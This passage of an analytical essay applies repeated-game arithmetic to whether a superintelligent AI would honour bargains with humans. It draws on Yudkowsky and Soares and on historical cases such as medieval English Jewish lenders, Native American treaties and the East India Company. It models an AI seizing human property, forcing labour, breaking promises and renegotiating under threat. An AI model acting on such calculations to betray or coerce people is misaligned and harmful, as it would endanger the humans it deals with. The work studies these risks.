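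Forced labor is the exception, because an AI that can make people work after taking their property loses only part of what it gained from them. Let f be the yearly value of that labor to the AI, after subtracting the costs of food, guards and lost output. Like seizure income, f raises P, so the highest discount rate at which the AI keeps the bargain is (g − f)/A. If f is at least g, no AI that discounts the future keeps the bargain.

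The server technician in the earlier example does work that would otherwise cost the AI 50,000 a year, and the AI gains 38,000 a year from the bargain. If it could seize assets worth 380,000 per worker, it would keep the bargain at discount rates up to 10 percent. But if it could also force the technician to work, and the technician did 80 percent as much, that work would be worth 40,000 a year. After spending 3,000 on food and housing and 7,000 on guarding, the AI would gain 30,000 a year from forced labor, and the highest discount rate at which it would keep the bargain would fall to about 2.1 percent.

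Those numbers depend on how much coercion costs, and a superintelligence might be very good at it. If constant automated surveillance cost only 1,000 a year and the technician still did 95 percent of the normal work, forced labor would yield 43,500. The AI would then do better by enslaving people than by trading with them, no matter how patient it was.

Thompson gives humans one more threat, which is to produce only enough zinc for themselves. He considers an AI that has only one chance to take what they produce and would steal a large surplus. Without a surplus, the AI can ignore humans, steal what little they have, or pay in advance for zinc they haven't produced yet. Let E be the AI's payoff from buying the zinc and I its payoff from ignoring humans. Since the zinc arrives later, the AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least I/E. With E = 4 and I = 3, the threshold is 0.75.

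Humans keep their side of that deal because the AI would otherwise seize whatever they had left. If humans withhold their output, the AI again loses only the gain from trade. The threat to withhold output doesn't protect anything that already exists, such as land, and it works only if the AI can't force people to produce.

### The last round

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to honor a deal with humans. They imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. Humans let it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

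Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise for two reasons. It probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, which the patience condition already assumes. And once it is a superintelligence, "there's no way for you to punish it for breaking its word".

In a footnote on repeated games, they write that an uncertain ending usually keeps cooperation from unraveling, but that sometimes it is obvious the game is over, because one side has become strong enough to betray the other with no realistic chance of later retaliation. They give the example of European powers that were, from their own perspective, in the last round when they drove Native Americans off land that treaties had promised them.

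An AI that is safe from retaliation can still lose the later benefits of cooperation, however, unlike a player on the last round. Someone who robbed the only bakery in town and got away with it would still have no bread next week if the baker closed. For the AI to lose nothing later by betrayal, it must be at least as well off in each year after the breach as it was under the bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires R − P to be zero or negative.

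Ending cooperation is very plausibly too weak a punishment to enforce the proposed deal, in which humans do their part at the start and the superintelligence then pays forever. Suppose the superintelligence earns 1,000,000 a year, has promised humans a tenth of that, and gains 1,000 a year from trade with them. If breaking the promise also ends the trade, it saves 100,000 a year and loses 1,000. R − P is therefore −99,000, and no amount of patience would make the superintelligence keep paying.

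But Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even small quantities of resources to keep a promise, which is harder to establish. Suppose the AI had promised only to leave humans their property, which it could seize for a one-off gain of 10,000 and 600 a year afterwards. If trade is still worth 1,000 a year, R − P is 400, and the AI keeps its promise at any discount rate up to 4 percent. Someone who expects lasting gains from trade would answer that the AI isn't on its last round as long as trade is worth more each year than the property would be. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that trade won't be worth more for long. The disagreement is then about how much human work would be worth to a superintelligence.

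Thompson argues that an AI would keep gaining from humans, but the AI in his repeated models skims or taxes what humans produce and never trades for it. So he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether catastrophe is likely, but gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to keep a promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that, whatever the payoffs, humans couldn't tell whether an AI had bound itself, even if it could do so. They compare this to buying a used car for 8,000 when it is worth 10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the car is at least 80 percent likely to work, but a salesman who can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. Two superintelligences might solve this problem by reading each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates only with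 programs that it can prove will cooperate with it. But humans can't read an AI's mind that well, let alone the mind of the superintelligence it will become.

A bargain that rests on the patience condition doesn't require the AI to bind itself, because the AI keeps its word only while doing so is in its interest. But humans would still have to estimate g, A and δ for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a weaker AI might make a promise sincerely and its smarter successor might not feel bound by it, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. The successor might also discount the future differently. If the weaker AI's discount rate was 3 percent and its successor's turned out to be 5 percent, the successor would seize the property in the last example even though the trade was worth as much as everyone had expected.

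## Arrangements that would lower the threshold

Humans can change some of the payoffs a superintelligence compares, though they can't make it more patient. Suppose again that trade is worth 1 a year to the AI and that it could seize assets worth 50 once. It keeps the bargain at discount rates up to 2 percent a year. If it discounts at 5 percent, it will break the bargain unless humans reduce what it can seize or increase what it would lose.

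### Exposing less

If the AI can reach only a share s of the assets, a breach gains it sA instead of A, and the threshold becomes

δ* = sA/(sA + g).

Expressed as a discount rate, the condition is r ≤ g/(sA). An AI that discounts at 5 percent a year keeps the bargain if it can reach at most 40 percent of the assets. At 40 percent, breaking the bargain would gain it 20 and lose it 1 a year, and at that discount rate the yearly loss is also worth 20.

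Exposing less property to seizure can sustain a bargain that no degree of patience would otherwise sustain. If the AI gains 1 a year from trade but could seize property for a one-off gain of 10 and an income of 1.5 a year, it is better off every year after a breach. If it could reach only half of the property, a breach would bring 5 once and 0.75 a year afterwards. That is 0.25 a year less than it gains from trade, so it would keep the bargain at discount rates up to 5 percent.

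However, a precaution helps less if it also reduces trade. If hiding a factory stops it from making what the AI buys, g falls along with A. If both fall by the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change.

Splitting a large deal into small steps, like Salib and Goldstein's small repeated contracts, works only under a similar condition. Suppose humans sell the AI 100 chips in ten lots of ten. If the other 90 are in a warehouse that the AI can reach, it can take all 100 on the first day. If humans make each lot only after the AI has paid for the previous one, it can take at most ten. (As in any repeated bargain, the AI also mustn't know which lot will be the last.)

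These arrangements depend on keeping s low when the other party can take anything within reach. A superintelligence might find what humans had hidden or learn to reach what they had moved away, and humans can't hide or move land and sunlight.

### Goods that don't exist yet

Raiders cannot seize goods that have not been produced. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, describes how villages in west central Africa relied on this in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, most often of about 70 or 80 people, traveled inland to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns to the interior and could escape to the coast with whatever they took. A village with stocks built up for trade was a tempting target, while one that produced only what it needed was hardly worth the journey but had almost nothing to sell.

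Credit let the villages trade without keeping stocks. The caravan paid first, and the villagers collected the ivory or rubber afterwards. If E is the caravan's payoff from trade and H is its payoff from staying at home, the caravan lends only if δ is greater than H/E, because the goods arrive a period later. Thompson adapts Leeson's model to an AI that pays for zinc in advance, replacing H with I, the AI's payoff from ignoring humans.

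Villagers usually asked for payment in things they would soon use up, such as alcohol, cloth and tobacco, so the caravan couldn't take the payment back on its next visit. They also took months or years to repay, which kept their stocks low. Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travelers, one of whom wrote that "the trader sees himself forced to give credits". Credit rarely appears in records from the first half of the nineteenth century, but it appears often after the Angolan slave trade was abolished in 1836 and ivory, rubber and wax became more important than slaves. Leeson takes this as support, because a village can leave rubber in the forest but can't leave people there. The timing fits, but his sources mostly cover the second half of the century, so the lack of earlier references to credit is weaker evidence.

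Both models understate how patient the strong party must be to pay in advance, because they discount its whole net gain, as if its payment also came later. With E = 4 and I = 3, Thompson's threshold, I/E, was 0.75. But if the AI earns the 4 by paying 6 now for zinc worth 10 next year, it compares 10δ − 6 with 3, so it pays only if δ is at least 0.9.

The models also end once the weaker side has delivered. An AI that came to collect the zinc it was owed could take everything else too, and people who expected that would have no reason to work off the debt. So the AI still needs a reason to leave them alone afterwards, such as the prospect of more zinc next year.

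Suppose, then, that the AI orders goods every year. They are worth v to it, it pays w in advance, and humans own other property worth B to it. After each delivery, the AI can seize the property and stop ordering, or it can go on ordering forever, which is worth (δv − w)/(1 − δ). It goes on if

δ ≥ (w + B)/(v + B).

With v = 10, w = 6 and B = 20, the threshold is 26/30, or about 0.867. It would be the same if the AI paid on delivery. Paying in advance stops the AI from taking finished goods without paying, but it also makes the AI wait a year for what it has bought, and the two effects cancel out.

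Making goods to order lowers the threshold, whoever pays first. If humans kept five years' supply in store, the AI could take goods worth 50 as well as the property, and the threshold would be 66/70, or about 0.943. Payment in advance still limits the damage if humans have misjudged the AI, because they lose their property but not a year's unpaid work.

Leeson found credit less effective where villages held their wealth as livestock or slaves. If a caravan could get W by plundering a village that had produced nothing extra, it would lend only if δ was greater than W/E. With E = 4 and W = 3.5, the threshold is 0.875. If W was above 4, the caravan would plunder at any discount factor. Most of what humans own is more like livestock, which can be seized immediately, than rubber that has yet to be collected.

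### Tribute

Humans could also pay the AI to leave them alone. If they pay a tribute of t every year until it breaks the bargain, the threshold becomes

δ* = A/(A + g + t),

and the highest discount rate is (g + t)/A. With g = 1 and A = 50, an AI that discounts at 5 percent requires a tribute of 1.5 a year. In general the tribute has to be at least rA − g. Humans in effect pay interest on their own property, at the AI's discount rate, less what their trade is already worth to it.

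The owners may not be able to afford this. If the property brings in 3 a year and they need 2 to live on, they can spare 1. That raises the highest rate to 4 percent, which is still too low.

The position is worse if the AI could run the property itself. If it could get the same 3 a year and had nobody to feed, it would lose nothing by a breach unless trade and tribute together came to more than 3. Trade is worth 1, so the tribute would have to exceed 2, but humans can spare only 1. The AI's patience would then make no difference. Tribute also fails if the AI can keep collecting it by force. The AI would then receive the tribute, t, whether or not it kept the bargain, so t would drop out of the condition, and humans would be paying the tax in Thompson's model of a dominant AI.

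In Leeson's villages, tribute went in the opposite direction. Headmen charged caravans for permission to trade, often in goods that the village would soon consume, and Leeson interprets the charge as a risk premium. Villages couldn't stop impatient caravans from robbing them, but they could recover the losses by charging the patient ones. Suppose four caravans in five are patient and the fifth steals goods worth 2. A charge of 0.5 on each of the four covers the loss. A caravan will pay a charge T only if δE − T is at least W. With E = 4 and W = 3, a caravan with δ = 0.9 would pay up to 0.6.

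The charge, T, compensates the weak but raises the threshold from W/E to (W + T)/E. A charge of 0.5 raises it from 0.75 to 0.875, so a caravan with δ = 0.8 that would have traded now has a reason to plunder. Humans who couldn't observe an AI's patience would run the same risk by charging it for access, and they couldn't spread the loss if they were dealing with only one AI.

### Larger gains later

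Humans might instead change the timing of the AI's gains. Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994) studies a company that invests in a country whose government could seize the investment. Investment starts below the efficient level and rises, while the company's expected future returns fall. This extends the older idea of the obsolescing bargain, in which an investor's position weakens once it has invested.

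Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proves a more general result. In Ray's model, one side can break the current agreement, and the other can only decline to make the next one. If the temptation to break agreements is a real constraint, every efficient arrangement settles, after a finite time, on the best terms for the side that could break it. In one example, a lender starts with small loans and takes everything they produce. The loans grow, and eventually the lender takes only enough to cover its costs and the borrower keeps the rest. The borrower repays the early loans because defaulting would forfeit the better terms later.

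Let V be the present value of what the AI will gain from the bargain from next year on. The AI keeps its word this year if V is at least as large as what it could seize this year. Suppose that trade creates a gain of 2 a year and the AI discounts at 5 percent. If the two sides split the gain equally, V is always 20. Now suppose humans keep the whole gain for 14 years and the AI gets all of it from then on. V still starts at about 20, but it grows by 5 percent a year until it reaches 40. Humans could therefore start with assets worth 20 within the AI's reach and gradually increase this to 40.

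Deferring the gains makes the AI no less likely to break the bargain at the start, so it helps only if humans can start with little at risk. Deferral can't protect assets worth 50 that the AI can already reach, because all the gains from trading forever are worth only 40. If the AI can dictate terms, humans also lose the early period in which they do well. And if the AI expects to have no use for humans in year 14, trade won't produce the gains humans promised it, so it has no reason to wait.

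### One person or everyone

An AI that wouldn't risk losing all human trade might still rob people one at a time. Suppose that a thousand people each own assets worth 10 to the AI, and that their trade is worth 1,000 a year to it in total, an average of 1 each. If the AI fills its most useful jobs first, losing any one person might reduce the value of that trade by only 0.1 a year. Robbing one person is then worthwhile at any discount rate above 1 percent. If robbing anyone ended its trade with everyone, even robbing all thousand would be worthwhile only at rates above 10 percent.

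Greif and colleagues found the same problem in medieval trade. In their model, which *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* sets out in detail, a city charges merchants a tax of τ on each unit of trade and spends c on protecting them. It can save c by leaving a merchant unprotected. Let e be the trade that one more merchant would bring, as a fraction of the average merchant's trade. If only the cheated merchants stay away, the city's threshold is

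δ* = c/(c + e(τ − c)).

With τ = 10, c = 4 and e = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.87. When the value of total trade is at its maximum, one more merchant would add nothing to it, so e is zero and the threshold is 1. The city then cheats a few merchants however patient it is. This holds even if word spreads and five times as many stay away, because losing them still doesn't reduce the value of total trade. A guild that can make all the merchants leave raises e to 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

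A guild could also lower the tax needed to keep a ruler honest. The tax works like tribute, because a city that collects more has more to lose. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 would protect merchants in a guild for a tax of 5, but would need a tax of 14 to protect single merchants with e = 0.1.

The history of Bruges gives this account some support. In 1280 German merchants, along with most other foreign merchants in Bruges, moved their trade to Aardenburg to protest their treatment by the city. They returned two years later with a new agreement, which Bruges kept with the Italians and Spaniards but not with the Germans. The German organization in Bruges could give orders only to merchants in the city, so others could ignore an embargo. In 1284 the German towns expelled Bremen from their trading posts abroad for refusing to join an embargo against Norway. When the Germans left Bruges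 on their own from 1307 to 1309, they won terms that the city respected, and trade flourished for the next fifty years. Two embargoes are too few to rule out other reasons for the change, but the city's patience alone does not easily explain why it treated the Italians and Germans differently after 1280.

The guild was effective because merchants could replace one another, so losing all of them did far more than a thousand times the damage of losing one. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) isolates conditions under which firms that compete in several markets find it easier to collude. Adding more of the same deal isn't enough. If each of the thousand people were worth 1 a year to the AI regardless of who else it employed, robbing one of them would be worthwhile at a discount rate above 10 percent, and so would robbing them all. Pooling would multiply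 A and g by the same number, which would leave the threshold unchanged.

Pooling deals, so that breaking one ends them all, can help when the deals differ. Suppose one deal has a seizure value of 10 and a trade gain of 2, and another has values of 30 and 1. Separately, the AI keeps the first at discount rates up to 20 percent and the second at rates up to 3.3 percent. If the deals are pooled, it keeps both at rates up to 3/40, or 7.5 percent. An AI that discounts at 5 percent would then keep both deals instead of only the first, but one that discounts at 10 percent would break both instead of only the second. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* adds that contact across markets always makes collusion easier if each further unit of profit is worth less to a firm than the last. That probably wouldn't help humans much, since a superintelligence with an enormous income from elsewhere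 would value one small gain almost exactly as much as the next.

A guild of all humans would lower the threshold to A/(A + g) but no further, because that formula already treats humanity as a single trader that stops all trade after any breach. Leeson points out that a boycott works when the weaker side can move and the stronger can't. That was true of merchants and cities, but it wouldn't be true of humans and a superintelligence.

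### Losses from other traders

As in the earlier comparison with government debt, robbing humans could also cost the AI its dealings with others, such as other AIs. Let z be what it would lose each year if they withdrew. Including z relaxes the assumption that humans' trade is all the AI stands to lose, and the threshold becomes

δ* = A/(A + g + z).

With A = 50 and g = 1, a loss of 1.5 a year is enough to deter an AI that discounts at 5 percent. If the AI sees only a one-in-three chance that the others will withdraw, their cooperation has to be worth 4.5 a year to it.

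Humans would benefit from this without giving anything up, but the other AIs need a reason to take part. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* explains why they might stay out. When a ruler drives some merchants away, the trade of those who remain becomes more valuable to him, so he has more reason to treat them well. Other AIs might likewise get better terms from an AI that had just lost its human suppliers. In Bruges, the Italians and Spaniards joined the embargo of 1280, but the Germans carried out the next one alone.

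Debt could give other AIs a stake in keeping humans safe. Leeson argues that a caravan with goods on credit to a village had a reason to protect it from other caravans, because only living and healthy people could repay. His main example, though, is of traders who arranged for caravans to be plundered because they felt cheated in their own dealings. It shows that they would punish a wrong done to themselves, but not that they would defend a village. If several AIs had paid humans in advance, each would lose something if another robbed the humans. But each might also fear that another would rob them first, and so seize the property itself.

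Modest versions of these arrangements can add up. If the AI could reach only 80 percent of the assets, humans paid it a tribute of 0.5 a year, and others would withdraw trade worth another 0.5 a year if it broke the bargain, it would have 40 to gain and 2 a year to lose. It would then keep the bargain at discount rates up to 5 percent. But the arrangements could also fail together, because an AI that grew strong enough to reach the remaining assets might also be able to do without the other traders. It would then have 50 to gain and only 1.5 a year to lose, so it would break the bargain at any rate above 3 percent.

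## Historical cases of strong parties and weak trading partners

Under the patience condition, a strong party keeps a bargain if its discount rate is at most (g − y)/A, where g is its gain from trade, y its income from seizure and A the one-off value of seizure. It should therefore be more likely to break the bargain when there is more to seize, when the weaker side's trade loses value, or when the strong party cares less about later years, perhaps because it is short of money or expects to lose power. These three predictions can be compared with history.

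The most useful cases are those in which the strong party could take what it had been trading for and would lose little except the trade. Such cases are rare, and in most of them several of the terms changed at once.

### English kings and Jewish lenders

Jews came to England after the Norman Conquest of 1066. The church forbade Christians to charge one another interest, and English kings barred Jews from almost every business with Christians except lending. Jews therefore made most of the loans that openly charged interest, and the kings taxed the lenders. The kings could also have taken everything the lenders had, since lawyers of the time held that whatever a Jew owned belonged to the king.

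Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, tries to explain why the kings protected these lenders for more than a century and then ruined them. A king could seize the lenders' bonds (their borrowers' written promises to repay) and collect the money owed. But he couldn't lend that money at interest without breaking the church's ban, so he would gain the capital once and lose the yearly tax. Barzel argues that the king's own interest was enough to make him keep his promise as long as the tax brought in at least as much as he could have earned by investing the seized capital. This is the earlier condition g ≥ iA, where i is the king's rate of return.

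Suppose the lenders have 20,000 out on loan and the king could earn 10 percent a year on that money. Seizing the loans would be worth 2,000 a year to him, so he gains more by leaving them alone if he collects 3,000 a year in tax from the lenders. If competition from other lenders cuts the tax to 1,500, or a profitable war raises his return to 20 percent, he gains more by seizing the loans.

The early history fits this reasonably well. Barzel cites an estimate that Jews paid the crown about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, or a seventh of its revenue. The historian Robert Stacey told him that the estimate understates the king's total revenue, so the real share was smaller. In return the kings helped lenders collect their debts, and from the 1190s they ran a compulsory registry of loans, which made the loans easier to enforce and to tax.

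The kings' treatment of individual lenders fits the formula even better, because the king took a lender's property once that person's lending could no longer bring him anything. A Jew who converted to Christianity lost the right to charge interest, and the king confiscated the convert's property. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) reports that Henry II seized the estates of rich moneylenders when they died, and that later kings were entitled to a third of a Jewish lender's estate. Taking only a third would have left the heirs with capital to lend.

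Barzel argues that the arrangement ended because the Jewish lenders' trade lost value. Italian lenders began doing business in England in 1223 and were very prominent by mid-century. The king didn't make them register their loans, so he presumably didn't tax them. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of all the Jews' movable property, and the taxes of the next two decades ruined the community.

Koyama doubts that the Italians displaced Jewish lenders, because the Italians lent only to a tiny elite. He puts more weight on the king's need for money. The table lists the assessments he reports.

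| Date | Tax assessed on English Jews | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1211 | £44,000 | King John is paying for wars in Wales and France |
| 1230s | Usually £3,000 | Lenders have several years to pay each tax |
| 1241 | £13,333 | Henry III has foreign wars to pay for, and Parliament has refused him new taxes since 1237 |
| 1244 | £40,000 | Lenders haven't finished paying the last tax |

A king's urgent need for money can explain both the tax of 1211 and what happened in the 1240s. Competition from the Italians can't explain the 1211 tax, because it came before they had a real presence in England.

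The taxes of 1241 and 1244 total £53,333, or nearly 18 years of revenue at £3,000 a year. Only a king who discounted at less than about 5.6 percent a year would have preferred the yearly revenue. Henry's own rate isn't known, but Koyama cites research showing that Italian bankers charged his son Edward I between about 14 and 140 percent. A king who borrows at 14 percent has little reason to protect an income that is worth keeping only at rates below 5.6 percent. The comparison is rough, partly because the £3,000 leaves out fines and death duties and the heavy taxes didn't stop all later revenue.

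By the same arithmetic, it seems earlier kings should have broken the bargain too. Aaron of Lincoln, the richest lender, left about £100,000 when he died in 1186, or 33 years of the whole community's estimated payments, yet Henry II waited until Aaron's death to take it. One possible reason is that the seizure value of a lender's bonds was much lower than their face value. Edward I seized £20,000 of bonds in 1290 and never collected most of the money.

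Barzel doesn't think the evidence can test whether kings confiscated when they had better uses for the money. A king who went to war because his enemy had weakened would have a greater demand for funds and a higher discount rate, but one who went to war because funds had become cheap would have a lower discount rate than usual. A heavy wartime tax therefore doesn't prove that the king had become impatient, although Parliament's refusal to give Henry money makes impatience likely in his case.

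Barzel calls his evidence "rather spotty" but thinks that, taken together, it strongly supports his account. That assessment seems generous. He predicts that English lenders charged more than lenders in places where rulers enforced the ban on interest less strictly. English lenders usually charged between 21⅔ and 43⅓ percent a year, compared with 20 percent in Spain and 23 to 37 percent in Italy, so the English and Italian ranges overlap. He also admits that he knew about the limits on Jews' occupations before he formed his hypothesis about them. The treatment of converts and the timing of the taxes are better evidence, but the timing fits Koyama's explanation at least as well as Barzel's.

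### The expulsion of 1290

In 1290 Edward I expelled all the Jews from England. Koyama argues that this was not the final seizure, because the king gained little from it directly. He gave the houses of prominent Jews to his supporters and left most of the bonds uncollected. Koyama thinks the community was still worth more to Edward as a source of revenue than the property he took from it.

Parliament granted Edward I a tax of £116,346, the largest single tax that any medieval English king received, on conditions that included an end to Jewish lending. Many landowners hated this lending because the king's taxes forced lenders to sell their bonds cheaply to rich courtiers, who then took the borrowers' land. If Jewish lenders had still been bringing in £3,000 a year, only a king who discounted future income at less than 2.6 percent a year would have turned the offer down. By then they were bringing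 in much less, because earlier taxes had impoverished them.

Such a payment can be added to A in the patience condition, but A then depends on what somebody else will pay to end the bargain, and the weaker side may have no say in that. Edward had already agreed in 1275 to end Jewish lending in return for a tax on wool, but many lenders had carried on. He also had a reputation for going back on his word. According to Koyama, expelling the Jews, the weaker side in the bargain, was the only way to convince Parliament that he wouldn't revive the lending.

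Religion may also explain the expulsion. Hostility to Jews grew during the thirteenth century, and the historian Robin Mundill thinks an illness in 1287 turned Edward towards God and affected his policy. Koyama replies that Henry III had forbidden Jews to leave England in the 1240s and 1250s, which makes no sense if he simply wanted to be rid of them. That is good evidence about Henry's motives, but weaker evidence about those of Edward, who did drive them out. There is some evidence against a purely religious explanation in France, where the king confiscated the property of the Jews and of the Templars, a Christian order that had become a major lender, at about the same time. Barzel notes that this also happened after Italians had become important in French finance.

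As long as lenders could move to another ruler's lands, the king risked losing all their future business if he took too much. By closing the ports to stop them from leaving, he could raise P, the formula's term for what he got after a breach, without making any new promise.

Koyama argues that barons and knights could hold an English king to his promises because they had soldiers, while Jews had no way to hold him to account. A king therefore had more reason to keep his word to barons and knights than to Jews, even though his patience was the same in both cases. Lords rebelled when they thought a king had broken faith with them, but Jewish lenders could only produce less revenue for him. The difference in treatment suggests that the prospect of war deterred English kings much more than the loss of a trading partner.

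### Treaties and battles in North America

The early United States recognized Native American nations as sovereign and bought land from them by treaty, but later it took more land by force. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) tries to explain the change by comparing the number of treaties with the number of battles. The American Conservative describes its model as a choice between fighting and negotiating based on their relative costs. Better weapons on one side make fighting cheaper, while land rights that other tribes recognize make negotiating cheaper.

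Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports the finding that from 1790 to 1840, United States treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade. In the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties stopped. The explanation is that the United States created a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers, and officers had their own reasons to want battles, such as promotion.

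Here the cost of breaking the bargain changed. Where seized land would yield more than trade with its owners, only the cost of war could deter an attack. Suppose peaceful trade with a nation is worth 1 a year, its land would yield 3, and a war would cost 40. The war would add 2 a year, a return of 5 percent, so a government that discounts at 6 percent doesn't attack. If the cost of war falls to 10, the return is 20 percent and the same government attacks. Settlers would also have reason to demand the war at its original cost of 40 if taxpayers elsewhere paid 30 of it. A superintelligence acting alone couldn't pass on its costs like this, but they might be very low to begin with.

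The timing makes the standing army a less complete explanation than it first appears. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' short account of the article, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830, more than a decade before the Mexican War. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act that year, so federal policy had hardened before the army grew. Treaties also ended partly because Congress decided in 1871 that the United States would make no more of them with Native nations, so their absence after that date doesn't show whether anyone was still willing to negotiate.

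A more basic problem is that treaties and battles don't necessarily show whether a bargain was kept or broken. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, place the treaties on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. They combine decade-by-decade figures on land cessions, treaties, reservations and population density, and find that even a small amount of settlement in a neighboring area sped up the transfer of land, and that treaty terms got worse for Native nations over time. They conclude that the United States gained bargaining power as its threats became stronger. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, also studies how force affected treaty outcomes, and describes a change from purchase early in the century to seizure later.

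These findings point to a kind of loss that the patience condition leaves out. A strong party can keep each agreement until it has the power to demand better terms in a new one. If a nation sold a tenth of its original land in each of ten treaties, each signed under a greater threat than the last, it could lose all of it without a formal breach. Carlos and colleagues point out that each sale changes the balance of power for the next, since the buyer's border moves forward and the seller's society comes under more strain. An AI could do the same to humans by repeatedly renegotiating.

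The Black Hills of South Dakota are a clearer test of whether more valuable assets lead to breach. In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which reserved the hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The gold suddenly made the land more valuable, with no comparable rise in the value of keeping the treaty. But by 1877 the army had also defeated most of the Sioux, so the land had become easier to seize. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation, which was possible because the Sioux had survived and the United States obeyed its own judges.

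Yudkowsky and Soares use these broken treaties as their example of a last round. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that the European powers had no spotless reputation to protect and may have felt little moral concern for strangers. If so, conscience and reputation were too weak to make up for the missing threat of retaliation. But Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that some European groups mostly kept their agreements and that some of the tribes still exist. The patience condition predicts this only if those agreements were still profitable. Law, conscience, or land that nobody else much wanted could also explain why some agreements were kept and some tribes survived.

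### The East India Company in Bengal

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the East India Company, an English trading company that helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's army, become the province's ruler. Soon afterwards, the Company itself effectively ruled Bengal.

The East India Company's treatment of Bengal's rulers was not a simple betrayal. Mir Jafar took power in Bengal in 1757, after the Company defeated his predecessor at the Battle of Plassey. He had promised it enormous payments and fell behind on them, so both sides had some grounds for complaint when the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim then resisted the Company, which fought him and put Mir Jafar back in 1763. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

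Before these events, the Company had mostly paid for Bengal's cotton and silk with silver shipped from Europe. After 1765 it could buy them with Bengal's own taxes, so it no longer had to give up anything of its own for them. In the formula, this makes y higher than g. If the Company sold cloth for 100 a year that had cost it 60 in silver, its gain from trade was 40. Taxes that covered the 60 would raise its gain to 100, less the cost of collecting them and keeping an army. As long as those costs were below 60, no amount of patience would have made honest trade more attractive.

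Bengal's weavers couldn't carry out a threat to end trade, because they needed to sell their cloth to live and the Company could pressure them to sell to it. Much of what happened resembles Thompson's model of a dominant AI that taxes people instead of trading with them. Many of the Company's officers wanted to make a fortune in a few years and go home, which complicates this reading because their short horizons could explain why they plundered Bengal. But the Company as a whole didn't need a short horizon to prefer taxes to trade.

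Yudkowsky and Soares note that many rulers have rewarded even foreign supporters generously. Such cases matter for judging how often strong parties break their word. Collecting well-known betrayals can't show how often this happens, because a broken bargain can leave behind a war, a law or a lawsuit, while one that both sides kept may leave almost no record. Neither Barzel's study nor Yudkowsky and Soares's examples provide a rate.

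### Rulers and superintelligences

A medieval king with a 4 percent chance of dying each year, who cared nothing for his heirs, would break any bargain in which the assets he could seize were worth more than 24 years of trade. An AI with backups might last much longer, so English history could make an AI look less trustworthy than it would be, at least where seizure brings a one-off gain and ends a larger income. North America and Bengal are reasons not to rely on this, because the United States and the East India Company could both expect to outlive any king, yet both took land or taxes that would produce income for generations.

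Rulers also had rivals. Barons could rebel, foreign powers could support a mistreated ally, and a government had to raise money from people who might refuse. These rivals sometimes restrained the ruler, but in 1290 Parliament granted Edward I a tax in return for expelling England's Jews. A superintelligence without rivals would have no one to restrain it and no one to pay it to get rid of humans, and these cases don't show which effect would be larger.

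The biggest difference between these cases and a superintelligence is that every ruler needed subjects. Kings lived on taxes from other people's work. The East India Company could profit from Bengal only if farmers and weavers stayed there, so its officials had a reason to keep them in place even after taking over. Settlers in North America mostly wanted the land without the people living on it, and those people were usually removed. If a superintelligence valued human land much more than human work, its position would be closer to the settlers' than to the Company's. But even the settlers had to farm the land themselves, and their government needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, so no strong party in the historical cases could do without human labor altogether.

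## Experiments on whether players follow the threshold

In the historical cases, payoffs and patience often changed together, and nobody recorded either precisely. In a laboratory, experimenters can hold the payoffs fixed and vary only the discount factor, δ. They usually do this by ending a repeated game at random, so that δ is the chance of another round.

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) is the closest test of the patience condition. In it, 100 students each played 24 repeated games against a computer program that they knew was using grim trigger. The screen showed the program's next move before the student chose, so students didn't have to guess what it would do. They also had little reason to be kind to a program.

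The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so δ* was (120 − 75)/(120 − 30), or 0.5. A student following the formula would always have defected in the sixteen games where δ was 0.1, 0.25, 0.33 or 0.4, and always have cooperated in the other eight, where δ was 0.67 or 0.7.

Students cooperated in 9.5 percent of first rounds when δ was 0.1 and in 76 percent when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues estimate that cooperation would rise less among experienced players facing other people, from about 16 to 63 percent over the same range.

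But cooperation rose gradually, with no sharp jump at 0.5. Across all rounds, students were about 47 percentage points more likely to cooperate at 0.4 than at 0.1, although defecting was the better choice in both cases. The increase from 0.4 to 0.67 was only about 19 percentage points. One possible reason is that mistakes lose fewer points near the threshold. A player who always cooperates instead of always defecting loses an average of 40 points per game at 0.1, but only 15 at 0.4.

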